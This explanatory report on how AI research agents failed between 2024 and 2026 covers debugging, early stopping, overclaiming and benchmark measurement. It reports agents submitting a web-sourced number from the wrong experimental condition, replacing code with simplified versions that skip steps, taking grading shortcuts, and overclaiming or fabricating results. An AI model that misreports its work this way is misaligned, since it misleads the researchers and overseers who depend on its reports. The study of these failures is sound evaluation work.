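# Which failures of AI research agents faded between 2024 and 2026, and which persisted

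## What is a research agent, and how can one tell that a failure has faded?

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to plan a study, write and run code, read the results and write them up with little human help. Early agents ran on chat models and often repeated the same failing command. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they act or answer. By the summer of 2026 agents could work for days. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented graphics processors for each of two research questions. The agents repaired their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers who had posed the questions graded the two resulting papers as they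 would conference submissions and rejected both.

Results like this, in which an agent does competent engineering but the study fails, contribute to a dispute about what agents still lack. On the fixable-gap view, each remaining failure reflects a separate missing skill, which training or better software around the model can supply. On the general-intelligence view, the remaining failures all come from the lack of one general ability and will persist until agents have it. A record of which failures faded between late 2024 and late 2026, and which persisted, is evidence in that dispute. Such a record is hard to compile because most studies test their models at a single moment.

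### The loop, the scaffold and one run

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (some researchers say harness), turns that text into action. It supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions and controls the order of events. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a very simple scaffold from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. The model writes one command in Python or in Bash, the language of the Linux command line. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, including any error messages, to the text that the model reads before writing its next command. The scaffold also keeps this text within the context window, the most that the model can read at once. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

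Scaffolds can do much more than this between two commands. METR ran o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024, in a scaffold that first asks the model for a plan, then for three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model scores each of the six commands twice, from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows the loop at work. The agent was GPT-5.4, a March 2026 OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI. It had to rerun a published study's code and report one number, a score for how well a classifier separates its classes. The study's demonstration script crashed when the agent ran it. The script loads data with sixteen helper processes that communicate through files whose paths can be at most 108 bytes long, and the agent's working folder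 was nested so deeply that the paths exceeded this limit. The agent diagnosed the problem, set the number of helpers to zero, ran the script again and finished after 69 messages.

The same model attempted the same task in another scaffold and found its input folder empty because the links to the data were broken. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experimental condition.

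A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls, code, logs and report. A wrong number from the web looks much like one from a faulty calculation, and a reader can tell them apart only by checking the trajectory. Trajectories of whole research projects are long. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the average run took 92 steps across six stages: forming an idea, searching the literature, running experiments, analysing the results, writing a report, and reviewing the agent's own report.

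### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

The task in that example is verifiable because the published code yields a known number, which a program can compare with the agent's answer. An open-ended task is a research question with no automatic score, where the agent must decide what would count as an answer. One of the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues used was open-ended. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a certain type of model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data, without access to the right answers for that data. It could measure many things, but no measurement would settle whether the alarm was worth publishing or whether another idea would have worked better.

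To grade such work, Kirgis and colleagues use what they call a shadow evaluation. They give the agent the research question from a paper that is not yet public and have the paper's authors grade the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem. But the sample is tiny (two papers, five runs in all), and the graders know that a machine wrote the text and may prefer their own approach to the question.

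*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the research question of a published paper and has them design the experiment themselves. For example, an agent might have to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage is in a long text. The published finding is hidden from the agent and serves as the answer key. In this example, accuracy is highest when the passage is at the beginning or the end and lowest when it is in the middle. A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into single claims and matches them. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, recall (R) is the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered, and the score, F1, is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P+R). An agent that gets half its claims right and recovers two fifths of the published ones scores about 44 out of 100. The strongest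 agents in the study, on models such as GPT-5, scored below 50. The method tests rediscovery, because it works only where somebody has already found the answer.

The evidence on change over time is best for the tasks that least resemble research. A program can score a verifiable task again for every new model at little cost, so the long series consist of such tasks. All 170 tasks in the series by Kwa and colleagues, which runs from 2019 to 2025, have automatic scores, and the team warns that this leaves less room for open-endedness and value judgments than real work has. Expert graders are slow and expensive, and nobody has them grade every new model.

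One also can't directly compare the two kinds of task within a study. Fei and colleagues used 70 open-ended tasks and 30 with an explicit target score, and reported the two groups separately throughout because they come from different fields and call for different kinds of contribution.

### Five failures

A failure mode is a recurring way in which runs go wrong, defined by what the agent does regardless of the final score. Five failure modes matter here.

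- Failed debugging: the agent meets an error in its code or computing environment and does not find and repair the cause, so that the run stalls or ends without a usable result.
- Premature stopping: the agent ends the run with budget left and the goal unmet.
- Overclaiming: the agent reports more than its own code, data and logs support, and in the extreme form, fabrication, it reports a source, number or run that does not exist.
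- Narrow exploration: the agent settles early on one hypothesis or method and, when that fails, does not backtrack, which would mean abandoning it and returning to the search for others.
- Inaction on known mistakes: the agent identifies a flaw in its own work and delivers the result unrevised.

A single run can show all five. Fei and colleagues, using a finer scheme of 45 patterns, recorded 12,712 instances in 800 runs, about sixteen per run. The five also differ in how much evidence they leave. A crash leaves an error message, and an overclaim often leaves a report that contradicts a file in the same folder. An agent that never thought of a second hypothesis leaves no such evidence, so a reader of the trajectory has to judge what a competent researcher would have considered.

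### The models, by half-year

A model generation means the frontier models released within roughly the same half-year. The table lists the main models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 7 October 2026. Where the exact release month is uncertain, "by" marks the latest possible date.

| Generation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | o1-preview (September 2024), o1 (December 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024, new version in October 2024) |
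| Early 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 (by mid-2026) |
| Late 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (by July 2026), GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Claude Opus 5 (by July 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |

The last two launches in the table are from September 2026. AFP reported the start of OpenAI's rollout on 3 September in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Reuters reported the other launch on 22 September in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Careful studies of trajectories take months and lag behind new models. Kirgis and colleagues published in August 2026 but ran their agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their findings do not cover the three newest models in the table.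 Google and several Chinese developers also release strong models, and five of the eight agents that Fei and colleagues tested ran on models from these developers.

### Why raw counts mislead

When one failure can prevent another, comparing how often a failure occurs in old and new runs is not a reliable way to tell whether it has faded. For example, a run that crashes in its first hour never produces a report, so it cannot overclaim in one.

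Suppose an agent attempts 100 different tasks once each in 2024, and a newer agent attempts the same tasks once each in 2026. In this invented example, 60 of the 2024 runs crash, and the agent overclaims in 30 of the 40 that finish. In 2026, 5 runs crash, and the newer agent overclaims in 57 of the 95 that finish.

| Invented figures | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that crash | 60 | 5 |
| Runs that finish | 40 | 95 |
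| Finished runs that overclaim | 30 | 57 |
| Overclaiming as a share of all runs | 30% | 57% |
| Overclaiming as a share of finished runs | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes as a share of all failures | 67% (60 of 90) | 8% (5 of 62) |

Going by the share of all runs, overclaiming has nearly doubled. The conditional rate, which is how often a failure occurs among the runs that got far enough for it to occur, has fallen from 75% to 60%. Both figures are correct, and a simple product connects them:

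share of all runs that overclaim = share that finish × conditional rate of overclaiming

For 2024 this gives 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, and for 2026, 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The first factor more than doubled, which outweighed the improvement in the second. If the second factor had stayed at 0.75, about 71 of the newer runs would have overclaimed.

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. For someone who has to check the reports, the problem has grown, because there are now 57 bad ones where there used to be 30. The conditional rate is the right measure of whether agents have become more truthful. The share of all failures is the least useful figure for tracking one failure. Overclaiming rises from a third of all failures to 92%, mostly because crashes went away.

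Even the conditional rate is not quite a fair comparison, because the runs that finished in 2024 were presumably the easy ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the newer agent overclaims on 20 of the 40 tasks that the older one could finish, and on 37 of the 55 that only the newer one finishes. On the tasks that both finish, the rate fell from 75% to 50%, a bigger improvement than the overall 60% suggests. The 67% on the remaining tasks has no 2024 rate to compare with. The cleanest comparison therefore uses only tasks that both generations complete, but very few studies publish enough detail to calculate it.

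The same problem occurs in real data. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 failed runs by o1, and assigned each to one category. Repeating a failed action accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 failures and 2 of the o1 failures, while abandoning the task too early accounted for 8 and 16. But the sample contains only failures, and o1 failed on fewer and harder tasks, as the team points out. If o1 failed half as often as GPT-4 overall, the two models would abandon about the same share of all the runs they started. The drop in repeated actions, from 39% of failures to 6%, is safer to believe, because a lower failure rate for o1 would only make the drop larger.

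Nadgir and colleagues found that 20 tasks in their benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, allowed shortcuts. The benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. The shortcuts were hard to spot while agents were weak, because weak agents did not get far enough into a task to take one.

### Other traps

A conditional rate can still mislead if something besides the model changed between two measurements. Task sets change. Nadgir and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark, CORE-Bench, after finding the shortcuts and 15 tasks with errors, so scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable. Scaffolds also change, often on the same day as the model. Kwa and colleagues gave o1-preview and o1 their own scaffolds because both models seemed to struggle with tools, so their comparison of GPT-4 and o1 failures also compares two scaffolds. The choice of scaffold can matter a great deal.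 GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the rebuilt CORE-Bench tasks in one scaffold and 94.9% in another.

Once the best agents solve 38 or 39 of a test's 39 tasks, the test can no longer measure improvement, and too few failures remain to classify.

The last problem is that failure counts depend on who or what labels the failures. Reading hundreds of trajectories by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers increasingly have another model mark the failures. Fei and colleagues checked how well this works on 50 trajectories that human experts had also labelled. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A model that read the transcript once reached 0.53, and a judge that could open the run's files and execute code reached 0.75. The second judge agreed with the humans on 92% of individual labels, but random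 marking at the same frequencies would agree on roughly 68%. The first missed more than a third of what the humans had marked and the second about a fifth, so two studies with different judges can disagree about identical agents.

The labels are also least reliable where they matter most. Fei and colleagues treat one of their four groups of patterns as lower-confidence throughout, because it depends more on judging the agent's thinking than on comparing files. That group contains three of the five failures above: fixation on a narrow set of hypotheses, stopping early, and failure to correct a flaw the agent has itself identified.

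### Which designs to trust

The best way to tell whether a failure has faded is to run successive model releases on the same tasks in the same scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues did this with five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, at the same reasoning setting in Codex CLI. With only 39 tasks, chance can still noticeably affect the results. The study also covers only one company's models over about seven months, on verifiable tasks. Kwa and colleagues' success rates over six years come close to meeting this standard because most of their models ran in one scaffold, but their sorting of failures into types does not.

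Testing several models at one date gives weaker evidence that a failure has faded. It shows whether the failure becomes rarer as models get stronger, but strength is a rough stand-in for time, because a weak model from 2026 has had 2026 training and may not fail as a strong model from 2024 did. Still, if the strongest and weakest models in a study overclaim equally often, progress so far has probably done little to reduce overclaiming. Fei and colleagues ran this kind of test on eight pairs of model and scaffold. They argue that the failures lie in the models, since the same patterns recur in all eight pairs. Six of the models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and can be compared fairly with each other. But no model in their list ran in two scaffolds, so the study does not show how much a different scaffold would have changed any one model's failures.

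The weakest evidence that a failure has faded is a comparison between separate studies from different years, because their tasks, scaffolds, budgets, judges and definitions all differ. Even when two studies use the same name for a failure, they may not mean the same thing. For example, "premature task abandonment" in the scheme of Kwa and colleagues includes submitting a solution without checking it, which an agent can do after using its whole budget.

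One well-documented run on a 2026 model is enough to show that a failure still occurs, but showing that it has become rarer takes two comparable measurements. Persistence is therefore easier to show than fading, so a record that relies on case studies will tend to understate how much agents have improved. A failure's absence from a small sample is also weak evidence that it has faded. If a failure appears in none of five runs, the number in the shadow evaluations, its true rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

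## Can research agents now fix their own code and computing environments?

Of the failures covered here, failed debugging has the strongest evidence of fading. In September 2024, the best agent on one benchmark could reproduce only about a fifth of its published results, even with the original code and data. By mid-2026, several agents could reproduce nearly all the results in a corrected version of the benchmark.

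Those scores mostly reflect progress on loud errors, which stop the program or print a message, as when a package is missing, a disk is full or a file path is wrong. Agents now repair most of these without help. With a silent error, the program finishes and produces a plausible number but has tested the wrong thing, perhaps because it skipped a step in preparing the data or reported the accuracy of a different model. Silent errors are harder to count, and they still spoil a lot of the strongest models' work.

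### What agents could do in 2024

The benchmark *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) consists of questions about the output of code from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, such as how accurate a neural network was after its tenth round of training. The same questions are used at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the agent gets the finished output and only has to find the answer in it. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, it gets the code, the data and a README file, and has to install the right software, work out which command to run, run it and find the answer.

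The agents ran on GPT-4o, a chat model OpenAI released in 2024, or its smaller version. The best agent solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level and 21% at the hardest. Because the questions were identical, most of the difference must come from installing and running the code. Assuming the agent could also have solved its hard-level successes from the finished output, it failed about two thirds of the tasks it could otherwise do when it had to produce that output itself. This figure is rough because Siegel and colleagues adapted the agent to each level. Conflicts between software package versions were one of the most common reasons for failure.

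These were also favourable cases. Siegel and colleagues took their papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit code together with a working computing environment. They kept only papers whose code they could run themselves in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command.

The second baseline is OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which entered agents in 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. For each competition, an agent had 24 hours and a graphics processor to produce a file of predictions, which a program compared with the human leaderboard. The best combination of model and scaffold was o1-preview in AIDE, which was built for Kaggle and keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until time runs out. It earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of attempts.

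Many of the other attempts failed before the quality of their predictions could matter. The table shows four models in the same scaffold. The last column divides the medal rate by the rate of valid files, which gives the share of valid files that won a medal.

| Model in AIDE | Submitted a file | Submitted a valid file | Won a medal | Medals among valid files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98.4% | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20% |
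| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 54.9% | 8.7% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.9% | 51.1% | 7.6% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 46.3% | 27.3% | 3.0% | 11% |

Nearly half of GPT-4o's runs ended without a file that the grader could score. Chan and colleagues found several causes in the transcripts. Agents ran commands that overloaded the machine's disk or memory, which killed their process and ended the run early. They rarely considered how long their code would take. They also often didn't use a tool that checked whether a submission was valid and returned an error message if it wasn't, although their instructions encouraged them to. Chan and colleagues don't report how many runs failed from each cause, so the share without a valid file is only a rough guide to how often errors were fatal.

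o1-preview won 1.9 times as many medals as GPT-4o. It submitted a valid file 1.5 times as often, and its valid files won medals 1.3 times as often (1.5 × 1.3 ≈ 1.9). So more than half of its lead came from getting to the end of the task at all. But the kind of failure changed as well. GPT-4o submitted nothing in 29% of runs and o1-preview in under 2%, while both submitted an unusable file in about 16%. The reasoning model had almost stopped failing to deliver, and was still delivering files that it could have checked with one command. This is a fair comparison of two models, though they came out about a month apart and so it shows little about change over time.

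The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is meant to carry out a whole study, from idea to finished paper. Its second version wrote three papers that went to blind review at a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many such papers and report only the successes. An accepted paper therefore does not show how many experiments crashed along the way.

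### The same tasks from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

The best data on change over time come from CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues' corrected 39-task version of CORE-Bench Hard. The five models tested cover August 2025 to March 2026, and all ran in the same version of Codex CLI at medium reasoning effort.

| Model | Tasks solved (of 39) | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 84.6% | 70.3–92.8% |
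| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 87.2% | 73.3–94.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37 | 94.9% | 83.1–98.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 38 | 97.4% | 86.8–99.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 94.9% | 83.1–98.6% |

All the intervals overlap. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 is four tasks, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about one time in four. The results are consistent with steady improvement but can't establish it. GPT-5 had already solved most of the tasks, which left later models little room to score higher.

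The version of the software around the model also affected scores. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in the version of Codex CLI used for the table than in a later one, where it ran far fewer commands. That gap is larger than the difference between the table's first and last rows.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested the five models on 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science, fields mostly absent from the main set. Accuracy ranged from 89.5%, for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, to 100%. The ability to get other people's code running therefore extended beyond the main set's fields, although 19 tasks are too few to rank the models.

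Most of the improvement must have come before this series begins, between the 21% of 2024 and the 84.6% of GPT-5. Those scores come from different scaffolds and different versions of the benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable. But the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran an agent in Claude Code on the old version, CORE-Bench Hard. After he corrected a few grading errors by hand, its score was close to perfect, up from a best of 21% in 2024 on nearly the same tasks. The scaffold changed along with the model, so this doesn't show how much each contributed.

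### What was wrong with the old tasks

The near-perfect score on the old version needs careful interpretation, because CORE-Bench Hard had faults that could raise or lower a score. Nadgir and colleagues looked for these faults by reading the logs of strong agents, using a language model to flag suspicious runs for human inspection.

Fifteen of the 45 tasks contained errors. Seven had graders that could reject a correct answer, for example because the agent reported an unrounded number from an output file while the answer key held the rounded number from a figure. Four were unsolvable, in one case because the dataset was no longer online. Three had unclear or faulty questions. In the remaining task, the question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key held the lowest. Errors like these lower the scores of good agents. Even with perfect grading of the other 41 tasks, an agent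 that solved every solvable task could have scored at most about 91%.

Twenty tasks had shortcuts that let an agent get the right answer, and so raise its score, without reproducing the study. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the code because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Another asked for a count that an agent could get by counting rows in a spreadsheet that came with the paper.

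Four tasks had both problems, so 31 of the 45 had at least one. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 new ones.

An agent that took every shortcut and solved nothing else would have scored 44%, so a score near 100% requires real reproductions on most of the remaining 25 tasks. A few of the 2024 successes may also have been shortcuts. Weak agents rarely got far enough to take one, but some shortcuts, such as counting rows in a file, don't require a working installation. Only a very large correction to either score would remove the difference between them.

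### Repairs on papers nobody had checked

The corrected benchmark still draws on CodeOcean, where somebody has already made the code work. This biases it towards papers that are easy to reproduce, which is a major limitation according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026). Published code is often in worse condition. Siegel and colleagues found that participants in a 2022 reproducibility challenge could completely reproduce only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers with public code and data.

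Nadgir and colleagues therefore ran a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, half of them award-winning machine-learning papers and half from a replication project in the social sciences. They did not limit the selection to papers known to be reproducible. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of their assigned papers, using GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI in half of the 50 sessions and no AI in the rest. Each session was limited to three hours. Sessions without the agent lasted about 2.1 times as long as those with it, and five of the 25 hit the time limit, while no session with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work on its own after a person started it.

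The logs also record obstacles such as missing tools, broken files and web pages that wouldn't load. The agents resolved 112 of 114 obstacles at least partly, while people working alone left 11 of 60 unresolved. The 112 figure probably overstates the agents' success, because this comparison seems to cover only the sessions that the agent completed by itself. Across all 25 sessions with the agent, the researchers reported 30 substantial obstacles, 10 of which needed human intervention. These researchers also co-wrote the study and knew which sessions used AI.

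Even so, the agents got past two thirds of the serious obstacles unaided, in code that nobody had prepared. That is a large improvement on 2024, when agents got stuck on package versions. But the only answer key was the published number, so the experiment measured how quickly people got to a result and could not show whether the result was correct.

### A finished project and two rejections

In reproduction tasks, somebody else has designed the study, but in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent has to build the whole project. The agents received the research questions of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first paper, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the "personas" of language models, which are stable patterns in how a model behaves. The agent had to find out whether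 one can split a persona into separate traits and control them by altering the model's weights. The second paper, from a group at the University of Toronto, was about the alarm for models of tabular data.

The papers' authors wrote the research questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought sufficient. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 at its second-highest reasoning setting, running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, along with credit for graphics processors, a Linux machine and full web access. It could delegate work to copies of itself and check its remaining time and money at any point. Its assignment was to produce a paper good enough for a top conference.

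The original authors then filled in a review form like the one that conference referees use.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran real experiments using hundreds of hours of processor time, submitted drafts to online reviewing services, collected the replies by email and typeset the papers. In the alarm project, four rented machines kept crashing and restarting because a system directory was missing. The agent found the cause and fixed it.

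People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw that crashed the session when the model's reasoning text came back in an unexpected form, they gave the agents an extra 24 hours, and they asked for a more readable rewrite of the finished papers. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical barrier the agents didn't overcome, but it was in the software running them, so it isn't a good test of their own debugging. The fix restarted the session 14 times in the alarm project and 5 times in the personas project, so the agents lost some of their memory of the work.

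Before sharing any results, the team asked twelve collaborators from AI research, evaluation and policy to predict them. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about debugging expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. They had a full description of the scaffold and were asked to judge what agents could do as of June 2026. Their predictions about the research itself were closer, with a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would get a "weak accept" or better. Many people who work with these systems seem to have had an outdated view of how well agents debug.

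The experiment tested only one model generation, so it can't show change over time. It does show that agents in mid-2026 could keep a project running for several days. A third run on the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, also got as far as a draft paper. The finding is slightly more credible because some members of the team have publicly doubted that AI is about to improve itself at a runaway pace, and successful engineering doesn't obviously support that view.

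### Errors that leave no message

The reviewers' objections to the two papers were about experiments that had run without errors. In the alarm project, the agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. It also built a detector that used only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this detector scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on data that had changed for real reasons. In the personas project, the reviewer found that the agent seemed to have picked the traits by hand and that its way of measuring them might be circular. Problems like these don't produce error messages, because nothing in the code is broken.

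Silent errors also occur in the much simpler setting of CORE-Bench, where one can count them. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to sort 56 failures from ten complete runs of the 39 tasks. The runs used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in four scaffolds.

| Type of failure | Cause | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No usable result | Ran out of time while trying one failed repair after another | 14 |
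| | Gave up without an answer | 7 |
| | Could not install required software | 6 |
| | Ran out of time because a process was slow | 3 |
| Wrong answer | Calculated or reported the wrong quantity | 18 |
| | Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 5 |
| | Rounding | 2 |
| | Wrong format | 1 |

Loud errors had not disappeared by early 2026, but how often they occurred depended heavily on the scaffold, and most runs had a time limit of only 45 minutes. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 failed 3 times in 78 attempts, and none of these failures was a crash. It calculated the wrong quantity twice and gave one answer in the wrong format. The two Claude models in Claude Code failed 7 times in 78 attempts, three of them because they ran out of time on repeated repairs.

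An agent's workaround can also turn a visible error into a silent one. On one task, Opus 4.5 could not get a required Java component to load in one of the scaffolds, so it replaced the original program with a simplified version. This version ran without trouble, but it skipped the data preparation and the answer was wrong. GPT-5.4 had a similar package problem on the same task in a different scaffold. It wrote a small substitute for the one part of the missing package that the program needed, kept the rest of the original code and got the right answer.

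Agents generally succeeded more often when they found the cause of a problem and fixed it in place (95% of 269 cases) than when they rewrote the program from scratch (68% of 59 cases). Agents may rewrite more often on harder tasks, which would explain some of the difference, but the difference was just as large on the 26 tasks where runs of both kinds occurred. A successful run is weaker evidence for an agent's result than it looks, because the agent may have stopped the crash by deleting the step that crashed.

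Some silent errors don't involve a mistake in the code. In one of the old CORE-Bench tasks, the correct answer under the 2016 version of Python used in the original paper was different from the answer under a newer version. An agent could install everything properly, see no error message and still get a different number.

There is good evidence that loud errors have faded. The best score on CORE-Bench Hard rose from 21% to nearly 100%, and in 2026 agents finished projects that most of the surveyed experts had expected to break down. For silent errors the evidence is mixed, even in CORE-Bench, where the question is precise and the paper's code already contains the right experiment. A task counts as solved only if the number is right, so there can be few silent errors behind a near-perfect score, and GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI calculated the wrong quantity in only 2 of 78 attempts. But in another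 scaffold the same model solved only about half of the tasks, and 21 of the 26 failures that Nadgir and colleagues recorded there, across three models, were wrong answers. When the agent has to choose the experiment, the evidence is a few detailed case studies, none of which compares silent errors across model generations.

### Replication without the original code

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October 2026, tests some of the work that lies between rerunning a study and designing one. It uses 93 published papers from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. The agent gets the paper, a description of the experiment to reproduce and the field's specialised simulation software, but no code that implements the experiment. It has to build the simulation, run it and submit a package that regenerates the evidence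 for the paper's claim.

The graders delete the agent's own output files, run its package again in a fresh environment and score only what that run produces. Experts wrote 3,168 criteria for the 93 tasks, covering three stages. Modelling is the choice of physical assumptions and settings, execution is running the simulation properly to completion, and validation is whether the processed results support the claim. A task counts as fully reproduced if it earns more than 90% of the available credit.

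The best of ten agents, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers, and 71 papers were not fully reproduced by any agent. The average agent earned 63% of the credit for modelling and 62% for execution, so failure to get started doesn't explain the low numbers. The average for validation was 43%.

Validation comes last, so a bad simulation also loses credit there, and lower scores are partly to be expected. But even among the 304 attempts that earned at least 80% for both modelling and execution, the average validation score was 58%, and only 53 attempts (17%) were full reproductions. In the design of one optical component, GPT-6 Astra received full credit for execution and 42% for validation. For a smartphone antenna, several models delivered simulations that reran without trouble but didn't show the performance reported in the paper. *PaperBenchX* attributes such results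 to errors in physical settings, in parameters or in how the agent extracted the numbers, none of which produce an error message.

An execution score of 62% also means that loud errors remain a problem in unfamiliar software, though the score covers more than crashes. It includes whether a simulation has settled on a stable answer and whether the agent kept the records to prove it. Average scores vary by field, from 34% for certain radio filters to 84% for computational materials science.

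Most of this compares agents at one date. But two of them were successive OpenAI models in the same scaffold, each at its highest reasoning setting, so they allow a comparison over a short period.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Papers fully reproduced (of 93) | 9 | 13 |
| Modelling | 69.9% | 72.7% |
| Execution | 71.2% | 69.4% |
| Validation | 45.3% | 52.8% |

Execution stayed about the same, and most of the improvement was in validation. This suggests that silent errors may have begun to decline in the newest models, but the evidence is weak because each model attempted each task only once and a difference of four papers could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the criteria that needed scientific judgement, including those for its own work, though any bias towards itself would have reduced the newer model's lead. GPT-6 Astra still missed nearly half of the credit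 for showing that its results supported the claim.

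## Do agents still stop too early or waste their time budget?

Through mid-2026, agents often made bad decisions about how long to work and what to spend the time on. Some stopped with much of the budget left and the goal unmet, while others worked until they ran out of time or money and had little to hand in. The studies below found both problems, but none follows either one across several model generations, so they can't show that the problems have faded. They do show large differences between models, and newer models don't always do better.

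### Agents that quit in 2025

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. They worked with one of each paper's authors to list the small requirements for replicating it, 8,316 in all, each of which a grader can mark as met or not. An agent's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets. The scaffold was a plain loop that ended when the model chose to stop or 12 hours had passed.

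Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. When Starace and colleagues read some of the logs, they found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either that the replication was complete or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. None of the models planned around the time limit. Starace and colleagues don't say how many runs ended early, so there is no 2025 rate to compare with later ones. Each agent also had to deliver a script that reran all its experiments. These scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, out of an allowed 12 hours, which suggests that the agents attempted little, although some scripts may have crashed.

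Stopping early lowered some models' scores a lot. In a second scaffold, which removed the option to end the run and prompted the model to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4%, though the new prompts may explain part of the gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell to 16.1%. But o1 made poor use of the extra time. Tripling the limit to 36 hours raised its score only to 26.0%. On a few papers that people also attempted, o1 wrote a lot of code in the first hour but hardly improved afterwards. The people, who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning, started more slowly and overtook it after 24 hours. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 reached 26.6%.

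### GPT-5 with twelve hours

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) set a harder task. They took five papers from 2025 conferences, removed the new method from each paper's code and left the older methods it was compared with. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, had to invent a method that beat the strongest older one. It had three runs for each paper, with 12 hours and $10 of model usage per run.

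The agent beat the older methods in 1 of 15 runs. In that run, on a problem about explaining predictions from time series, it also beat the published method, which it had not seen. The papers were divided into 39 smaller tasks, and on average the agent produced valid results for only 26.5% of them. Garikaparthi and colleagues list impatience and poor management of time and resources among the recurring causes of failure.

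Their examples include both giving up too early and waiting too long. In one run, the agent had a tool for starting several training jobs at once and checking on them later. It started three, assumed they had failed because their logs were empty, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. Its final score was zero. In another run on the same paper, the agent sent more than 55 messages to check on a stalled training job, reading the same line of the log each time without noticing that nothing was happening. On a different paper, it saw an error message and then kept checking for another 22 messages until the same error appeared again. In all three cases, the agent failed to find out whether the job was still running.

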